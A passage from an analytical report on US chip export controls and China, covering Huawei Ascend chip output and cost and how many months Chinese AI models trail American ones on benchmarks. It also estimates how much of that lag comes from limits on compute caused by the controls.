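| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

A shortage of memory is the main limit at first. By 2028 it has eased considerably, and the weakness of Huawei's chips matters almost as much. The Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

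China's chips can stay the same number of years behind Nvidia's while the difference in speed grows. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the difference between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. A Council on Foreign Relations article that supports keeping the controls also forecasts a 17-fold difference by then.

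Several of Epoch AI's assumptions could prove wrong. It counts only chips with Chinese HBM, which leaves out the 950PR. Including that chip would raise Huawei's all-Chinese output in 2026 from about half a per cent of Nvidia's to about 2 per cent. Epoch AI also treats CXMT's 30,000 wafers a month as the rate at the end of 2026, not the average for the year. Together with the five-month wait, this cuts its estimate of chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three-quarters. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

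The forecast could also be too high, because it assumes that SMIC can make enough logic dies and that packaging firms can assemble them. If either fell short, some of the extra memory would go unused.

SemiAnalysis has been more optimistic, at one point expecting Huawei to make millions of chips in a single year before running short of HBM in the next, while Epoch AI's figures stay below two million even for 2026. Huawei's plans have also become more ambitious. In 2025 it promised the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028, according to Caixin Global (2025). In September 2026, after Epoch AI had made its forecast, Huawei moved a version of the 960 forward to the first quarter of 2027 and promised a new chip every year until 2029 (Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, in the state-run Global Times). Each generation is supposed to double the speed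 of the last, so having the next generation early would at best double the speed of a given year's chips, but it would not produce any more memory.

Most of that doubling has to come from putting more silicon in each package, since SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 per cent more transistors in the same area. Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips because small dies are easier to make without defects. If 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies worked, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. If Huawei stacked pairs of dies without testing them first, both dies would work in about half of the phone chips and in between 1 and 2 per cent of the large ones. Huawei doesn't plan to stack an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects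 to sell stacked chips made with denser silicon.

Under optimistic assumptions, China's memory industry could grow enough for Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would equal most of the AI compute that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Better methods would also let each chip do more by 2030.

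### What a dollar buys

Compute also becomes cheaper as chips improve. The table uses figures from Blablová and Rahman for speed in 16-bit arithmetic, measured in trillions of calculations a second, and for speed per dollar, measured in billions of calculations a second per dollar.

| Year | Nvidia chip | Speed | Speed per dollar | Huawei chip | Speed | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
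| 2020 | A100 | 312 | 13 | 910A (2019) | 256 | Unknown |
| 2022 | H100 | 989 | 22 | 910B | 376 | 22 |
| 2024 | B200 | 2,250 | 64 | 910C | 752 | 29 |

Nvidia's V100 offered 6.7 in 2017, so computing speed per dollar rose by about 38 per cent a year from then to 2024. Training methods improved much faster. Chip improvements still matter because they add to whatever a developer gains from spending more.

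Chinese buyers of domestic chips have received only part of this improvement. In 2022 a dollar bought as much speed from Huawei as from Nvidia. Over the next two years, speed per dollar nearly tripled for Nvidia's chips and rose by about a third for Huawei's. In the table, Huawei's 910C is exactly twice as fast as the 910B. It has a second logic die, which doubles the speed but also requires twice as much silicon, so it does little to make computing cheaper.

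The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from slower chip improvement. Suppose a capability needs 100 times the compute a developer has today, the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, and the developer doubles its spending every year. If its chips improve as fast as Nvidia's did from 2022 to 2024, it reaches the capability in about 24 months. At Huawei's rate, it takes about 29. For a capability that needs 10,000 times the compute, the delay grows from about five months to about ten.

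That example may exaggerate the difference in rates, because the H100's launch price of $44,000 was high. At $30,000, Nvidia would already have been ahead in 2022 and would have improved more slowly afterwards. The example also assumes that developers can buy as many chips as they can afford. Huawei can't make that many, so the shortage probably delays Chinese developers more than the price does. Companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy licensed H200s benefit more from the improvement.

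For 2026, Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT using 4-bit arithmetic, so the speeds are not comparable with those in the table above.

| | B300 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $40,000 | About $20,000 (assumed) |
| Speed per dollar (billions of calculations a second) | 340 | 100 |
| Memory speed per dollar (gigabytes a second) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A dollar buys 3.4 times as much calculating speed from Nvidia as from Huawei, but the same memory speed from either. Huawei's chips are therefore poor value for training but competitive for writing answers. This fits the practice of many Chinese companies, which have kept Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's Ascend chips to serve users.

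The tie between Huawei and Nvidia on memory speed per dollar depends on an assumed price for the 950DT. If it sold for $30,000 instead, a dollar would buy a third less memory speed from Huawei than from Nvidia. Chinese prices may also not cover the full cost of production, since low yields make the chips expensive to produce and the state subsidises the industry. Electricity adds to the running cost, because the 910C needs about twice as much as a B200 for the same calculation.

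### Old centrifuges and old chips

1960s-style centrifuges make the same weapons-grade uranium as the latest European machines, so once a country can build enough of them, refusing to sell it better ones no longer keeps it from getting the bomb.

Less advanced chips can also reproduce older AI capabilities. About 20,000 Ascend 950DTs have the combined peak speed of 10,000 H100s, enough to repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's in roughly two months if the software worked equally well. Huawei's estimated output of 950DTs in 2026 would fill 16 such clusters. Denying China foreign chips can therefore no longer keep it from training models at that scale.

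Chip denial is stronger than nuclear denial for preserving a lead, provided that Nvidia and its suppliers keep improving their chips and that more compute keeps producing better models. A developer that uses chips four years behind the best ones has to buy several times as many to match a competitor, along with the buildings and power to run them, and the next year the competitor will have better chips again. China could therefore master every step of making a 2022 chip and still be well behind in 2026. If chip progress slowed sharply, a four-year lag would soon matter much less.

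### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

Critics argue that denial is creating the Chinese industry it was meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chip production has sped up as American controls have tightened. ASML likewise argues that a blockade under the MATCH Act would speed up the growth of China's own equipment industry (凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026)). ASML would lose sales under the bill, but its argument could still be correct.

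Chinese state investment in chips was rising long before the October 2022 export controls. China's main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second increase was larger, so the controls may have added to the effort. However, the United States had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, which complicates any comparison of investment before and after the controls.

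Nvidia's market share is better evidence for the critics. The company had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before the controls, and Jensen Huang put the figure at 50 per cent in May 2025. Chinese companies that had little reason to put up with Huawei's software now use it, and their complaints help Huawei fix it. However, any effective ban would reduce Nvidia's share, even if Chinese factories made no extra chips.

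Huawei's output of AI chips has grown. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, and Epoch AI's figure for all its AI chips in 2026 is more than seven times as high. There is no good figure from before 2022 for comparison. Huawei would probably have expanded even without export controls, because demand for AI chips soared everywhere after the release of ChatGPT. Much of its growth up to 2025 also came from TSMC dies and Korean memory, so that growth is weak evidence of what China can make alone. A better sign of self-sufficiency is that about two-thirds of Huawei's chips in 2026 probably use Chinese memory, though most of those use the slower kind.

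The speed of the chips is the strongest evidence against the critics. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Chinese chips have fallen further behind Western ones since 2020. The A100 was only 1.2 times as fast as Huawei's 910A that year, but the difference grew to 2.6-fold in 2022 and threefold in 2024. Blablová and Rahman describe Chinese hardware as catching up, from about a tenth of the speed of Western chips in 2018 to about a third in 2025, but that gain had all come by 2020. By Epoch AI's measure, each Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C it follows, now that Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC.

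Biren, another Chinese designer, announced a chip in 2022 that was on paper slightly faster than the H100. Biren needed TSMC to manufacture the chip and could not sell it after the export restrictions. Without the controls, China would probably have better Chinese-designed chips by now, still made in foreign factories.

The controls have probably increased the effort China puts into making chips at home, while making those chips slower and scarcer than they would have been. The critics' argument is more convincing for the 2030s. If China develops its own lithography machines and memory partly because foreign ones were unavailable, later American governments will have much less to withhold.

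## How far Chinese models have trailed since 2022

Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. For models released in 2026, estimates of the gap run from about five weeks to about eight months. Much of that spread comes from analysts using different tests and definitions of the gap.

### Tests of general ability

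Epoch AI has one of the longest records of this gap, based on a capabilities index that adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Through December 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months.

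Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Open-weight models are a rough stand-in for Chinese ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

Open models are a poor stand-in for Chinese models in earlier years. The three-month average for open models covers almost the same period as the seven-month average for Chinese models, but it includes American models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. That model was 71 days behind the leaders when Meta released it in July 2024, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so the four-month figure is close to a comparison between China and the United States.

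Raschka uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and finds larger gaps. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, but it publishes its score on each test.

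### Tests of hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short security tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks and one almost seven months old on the longer attacks. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

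In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure is not good evidence that the gap widened over the summer. However, AISI had warned that Chinese models might not soon repeat the progress of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two American models from April 2026. Those models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had only matched the models that came before them.

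Individual results vary widely. A joint British and American assessment in July found Kimi K3 significantly below the best models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Three weeks later, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks.

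### What users prefer

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American and Chinese models differed by 2.7 per cent in user-preference ratings in March 2026. Such ratings come from sites like Arena, where people ask a question and pick the better of two anonymous answers. A percentage is a poor measure of this difference because the ratings have no natural zero. If the top ratings are near 1,500, 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which on the usual scale means users pick the higher-rated model about 56 per cent of the time.

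Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July Kimi K3 finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking, and above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. The same model scored less than half the American average on hacking. Many everyday questions are easy enough for several models to answer well. Users then choose by style, so a model can please them without matching the leaders on hard problems.

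### Two gaps from the same scores

The definition of a gap matters because companies release models at irregular intervals, and a follower's score rarely matches a leader's exactly. These three scores come from Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |

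GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, a små difference given that Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for GLM-5.1 is more than nine points wide. If a follower has to equal or beat the leader's score, GLM-5.1 had not yet caught up with GPT-5 and was eight months behind. If scores within one point count as equal, it had caught up, and the gap is 4.6 months, measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model clearly better than GLM-5.1.

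Epoch AI's four-month average lag for open-weight models depends on a similar choice. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the open model is better. Requiring a higher score would raise the average to six months.

The size of the gap also depends on the dates used. Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September 2026. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights on 4 November. The gap is 52 days if measured to the start of sales and 64 if measured to the release of the weights. Raschka's figure of 93 days also counts the time between the release of the weights and his own calculation. Of the three figures, 52 days is the best measure of when a Chinese company first had the capability.

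But K3.1 Pro was also the first Kimi model to pass the older Fable 5 on this index, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Moonshot took 136 days to match Fable 5 but only 52 to reach the highest level that K3.1 Pro attained. A follower that improves in jumps looks closest on the day of a release, so measuring only on those days understates the usual gap.

Estimates of the lag can be even longer when they forecast when Chinese models will match today's leading American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in July that Kimi K3 was at a level American models had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview by March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

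### Public tests and private ones

Developers can train their models for the kinds of questions that appear in public benchmarks, but this is much harder when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

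CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. The table gives percentage scores on two public tests, one of school competition mathematics and one of software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), and on a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| Software repairs (public) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 87.1 |
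| Rewriting programs (private) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Training for public tests probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The private test also leaves more room for a real difference to appear, because rewriting an entire program is harder than fixing one fault in it, and all three models already score near the maximum in mathematics. The two American models also swap ranks between the software tests, which is a reason not to rely on any single test.

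The mix of subjects tested has a similar effect. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and it beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and few tested advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 scored lower than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. scaling01 calculates that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' main index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. On Epoch AI's broader index, K3 was more than four months behind.

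### Models that companies hold back

All these comparisons use released models, and American companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves for months. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company gave the model to selected organisations in April, and on 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, which has about the same score on Epoch AI's index. If the February version was as good as the later version, Anthropic had that level of capability three and a half months before it would appear in a comparison of public releases.

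Chinese companies also hold models back before release, so only the difference in waiting time affects the gap. scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month. But Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios. The true gap is probably longer than the published figures, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

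### Wider, narrower and wider again

No Chinese model in Epoch AI's data passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. In November 2023, Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI, was roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

DeepSeek then closed much of the gap. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis' combination of four tests, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's count, and *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around then.

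Chinese scores hardly rose in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.8 on Epoch AI's index in July. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 followed between September and December with scores between 144.9 and 146.5. The best American score rose from 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 in April to 154.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December. CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November, but behind the leading American models. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap might be widening.

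The table tracks the gap from then on. The last column gives the months since an American model first scored higher, with no allowance for ties. The Kimi K3 figures come from scaling01 and are based on early results.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Leading US model at the time | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | o3 (147.3) | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 7.5 |
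| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | Claude Fable 5 (160) | 4–5 |

The gap in points grew from about 5 to nearly 8, then fell to about 4.5. The gap in months varies more, and a score increase of less than two points cut it from eight months to five within two weeks in April 2026. CAISI's and AISI's results also suggest that the gap narrowed during the first half of 2026.

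The gap may have narrowed further since. By Raschka's measure, the lag on the day a model's weights came out fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. K3.1 Pro would probably compare less well on a broader test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had by then reached 166 on Epoch AI's index. To match that score, Moonshot would have had to improve on Kimi K3 by more than ten points in about three months, a gain that takes the American leaders about nine months at their recent pace.

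Chinese models trail by much less than they did in early 2024, but the gap has both widened and narrowed since DeepSeek-R1's release. Most broad tests in 2026 put it at four to eight months, while tests that favour everyday usefulness put it at one to three.

### What the scores leave out

A benchmark score measures what a model can do. It doesn't depend on whether the developer has enough chips to serve a thousand customers or a hundred million. Two companies with equally good models would therefore look identical in every comparison above, even if one had a tenth of the other's chips.

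Chinese developers have repeatedly run short of chips for serving users. In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped customers from adding credit for almost three weeks because it had too few servers. Zhipu limited sales of its programming subscription in January 2026 for a similar reason. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. None of these companies has said how many customers it turned away.

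Low prices can hide this kind of shortage. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but these prices don't show how many such tests a company could run at once. scaling01 adds that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than the American models, so it needs more computation, and therefore more time on scarce chips, to reach an answer.

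Chips that are serving customers are not available for research. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to meet customers' demands. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. Companies do not publish lists of the experiments they could not run, so outsiders see the effect only later, in weaker models, and even then cannot separate it from other causes.

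DeepSeek has been the most open about the effect on its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 said the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10²⁵ calculations, less than half what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier.

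Delays are harder to attribute to chips. Reuters reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek hoped to release R2 by May, but the company released only updates to its existing models until V4 in April 2026. Some of the delay came from its failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips. Liang was also reportedly dissatisfied with R2's performance, which more chips might or might not have fixed.

These statements come from people with something to gain. A developer can blame a chip shortage for a disappointing model, and a company that wants investors or customers has reason to understate one. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. His statement and Tencent's later complaint can both be true, since a company can reserve its best chips for training and let its cloud customers wait.

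Turning customers away also leaves less money for the next model. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert treats long-run competition between open and closed models as more a matter of economics than of ability. On that view, a Chinese company could stay within months of the leaders on every benchmark and still fall further behind in revenue, and later in the compute that revenue buys.

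## How much of the gap the chip controls explain

Export controls can hold back Chinese models only by reducing the compute available to their developers. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, and this may explain the whole gap between their models. But they would probably have had less even without the controls, so the controls caused only part of the difference in compute.

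### How much compute China has

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. The Chinese figure covers legal imports and Huawei's chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 per cent.

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents also includes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers had sold worldwide.

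Nick Corvino's matching estimate, based on the work China's chips have to do, is weaker support than it seems because it depends heavily on an assumed rate of use. Corvino estimates that Chinese AI services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. If chips that serve users are working 55 per cent of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them, plus about 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, which raises the total to about 2.8 million. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent 1.9 million.

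Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice, since the 55 per cent already covers quiet hours and spare capacity. The work under way at an average moment is equivalent to about 237,000 H100s for serving users and 34,000 for training. Dividing the total by 20 per cent gives only 1.4 million.

China's AI compute reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025, according to a speech on the website of the country's National Data Administration. An H100 does about one petaflop (10¹⁵ calculations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, so this is roughly 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without rented chips. If the officials were counting in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast, their figure would equal only about 800,000 H100s.

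The total could also be higher than ChinaTalk estimates. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts could be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling. Some of those chips may have arrived in 2026, after ChinaTalk's count.

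Combining these studies can count some chips twice. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million already includes 452,000 smuggled chips, so adding Epoch AI's 660,000 would count many of them again. A chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia and rents to ByteDance is in both Epoch AI's American total and ChinaTalk's Chinese one. A comparison of the two countries' capacity to train models should count that chip only for China, which is using it. Megaspeed's missing chips could be in China or still in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant, so each should be counted as either smuggled or rented abroad, but not both.

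If China can use 2.8 million of the world's 20 million AI chips, everyone else has about six times as many. Counting only the chips Chinese companies own would make the ratio about 19 to 1.

### The gap that compute would predict

Companies build the models, so the compute ratio between leading developers matters more than the ratio between countries. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that its compute was growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic probably had at least a million.

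No comparable figures exist for Chinese developers. If five of them shared all 2.8 million equally, each would have a third as much as OpenAI. That estimate is too high, because many of the chips do other work or sit unused. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused, many of them in badly run state-owned data centres. For a low estimate, a company with a quarter of Corvino's 128,000 training chips would have about a fiftieth of OpenAI's total, although that total includes the chips that serve OpenAI's users.

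The table applies the delay formula to ratios across this range, assuming that both developers have equally good methods and that their compute grows fourfold a year. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the slowest rate, with the compute needed for a given capability halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year.

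| US developer's compute relative to Chinese developer's | Gap if requirement falls 2.8-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 6 times | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 12 times | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 50 times | 19 months | 13 months | 9 months |

Most broad tests in 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind. A sixfold compute ratio predicts roughly that gap, so compute alone could explain it. A threefold ratio with slow progress in methods, or a twelvefold ratio with fast progress, could also explain it. This comparison rules out little except the fiftyfold ratio, which predicts too long a gap at every rate of progress.

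If the predicted gap were longer than the measured one, Chinese developers would have had more compute than analysts think, used it better, or saved some of it by copying. If it were shorter, something besides the amount of compute would have to be adding to the gap, such as weaker methods or trouble with Huawei's software.

DeepSeek-R1 is a more direct test because Epoch AI has estimated that it took about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1. At Egan's rate, a tenfold difference would mean a gap of 11 months, but R1 came out only a little over four months after o1. If compute grew fourfold a year, the compute required would have had to fall about 160-fold a year to explain so short a gap. Copying is a likelier explanation, and Egan notes the widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or informal conversations in Silicon Valley. However, the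 estimate for o1 is speculative, and R1 is a single model.

The formula doesn't predict the order of American companies very well either. It would put Anthropic up to two or three months behind OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet both announced models with large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up. In China, several of the best models of 2026 came from Moonshot and Z.ai, which are much smaller than Alibaba or Tencent. Evidently, how well companies use their chips can put them a few months apart.

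### How much of the difference comes from the controls

Suppose the ratio is six, and that without controls it would have been two because American companies would still have spent more. The controls then account for a factor of three. The delay formula makes the predicted gap proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, so the controls cause ln(3)/ln(6), or about 61 per cent, of that gap. The next table shows the result under other assumptions about what would have happened without controls.

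| Ratio without controls | Share of predicted gap due to controls | Months, requirement falling 2.8-fold a year | Months, falling 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal compute) | 100% | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 61% | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 23% | 2 | 1 |

Nobody can observe the ratio in the first column, but McGuire thinks it would have been low. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he argued that China scales up almost every other technology, that the state would have subsidised AI heavily, and that China would have some of the world's largest data centres if it could buy the chips.

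Spending suggests a higher ratio. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, spent $7.6 billion on all equipment and buildings in the quarter that ended in September, a pace of about $30 billion a year. Before October 2022, Chinese customers could buy as many A100s as they liked, and ChinaTalk roughly estimates that they bought 198,000 in two years, equivalent to only 62,000 H100s. But few companies anywhere wanted AI chips on today's scale before ChatGPT, and Chinese companies now spend less partly because they can't get the chips. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese AI was short of both compute and capital.

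A ratio of two to four without controls seems plausible. If so, the controls account for roughly one to five months of the gap, and other causes for the rest. The calculation leaves out any effect on the leader. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China go to other customers, mostly American, which could widen the gap a little without delaying China further.

### Rival explanations and their timing

Each possible cause should have affected the gap at different times.

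| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Chip controls | The gap widens after October 2022, with a lag, and again after each tighter rule |
| An older gap | Chinese models already trailed before October 2022 |
| Lower investment | The gap narrows as Chinese companies spend more |
| Talent | The gap changes slowly, whatever the rules |
| Late enforcement | Little effect while Chinese companies could still get good chips, and a larger one afterwards |
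| Learning from US models | Chinese models match each American advance some months later but do not overtake |

The gap existed before the first controls in October 2022. That August, Tsinghua University and Zhipu released GLM-130B, which roughly matched GPT-3 on English tests, 26 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. One model is weak evidence, and few Chinese companies were then racing to build large language models. Still, the gap was 14 months for GPT-4 and is shorter now, so it has narrowed while the controls have been in force.

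Restrictions on chipmaking tools began before October 2022. AI Frontiers dates the escalation to 2018, when Washington began urging the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines from SMIC, which would otherwise have received its first in 2019. By its estimate, without the restrictions SMIC would now be the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, close behind TSMC. But Chinese developers could still buy Nvidia's best chips until autumn 2022, so the restrictions on tools can hardly explain why their models trailed before then.

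Since 2022, the gap has not closely tracked the chip controls. It was smallest around January 2025, more than two years after the controls began, when DeepSeek was using H800s that Nvidia had sold legally. It widened in the second half of 2025, after Washington had blocked H20 sales for three months. That timing is consistent with late enforcement, but the H20 was a poor chip for training. The gap then narrowed during 2026, although very few H200s were reaching China. Growing access to rented chips could explain the narrowing, but nobody has measured that access month by month.

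Two forecasts from 2025 show how hard it is to predict the controls' effect on the gap. In May, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. In July, Egan wrote that the gap should widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. Chinese models did not catch up in 2025, and the gap widened for only a few months.

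Investment fits the recent narrowing of the gap better. Alibaba's capital spending in its latest quarter was 60 per cent higher than a year earlier. But this explanation works only if Chinese companies could still spend the money on compute, by renting it abroad or buying chips from Huawei.

A shortage of talent is the weakest explanation for the gap. Brookings reports that as many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese. Their skill helps explain why the gap is not longer.

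The record fits well with the idea that Chinese developers learn from American models. They have matched reasoning models and other American advances within months, and have done better on public tests than on private ones. Brookings argues that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese companies also publish real innovations, which American researchers recognise. Neither observation shows that the controls had no effect, because copying that would have happened without the controls narrows the gap but doesn't shorten the delay the controls cause.

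Developers who face no chip controls can trail the leaders by as much as those who do. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the leaders in early December 2026, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A six-month gap is therefore not in itself evidence that a developer has been denied chips.

### The case that the effect grows with time

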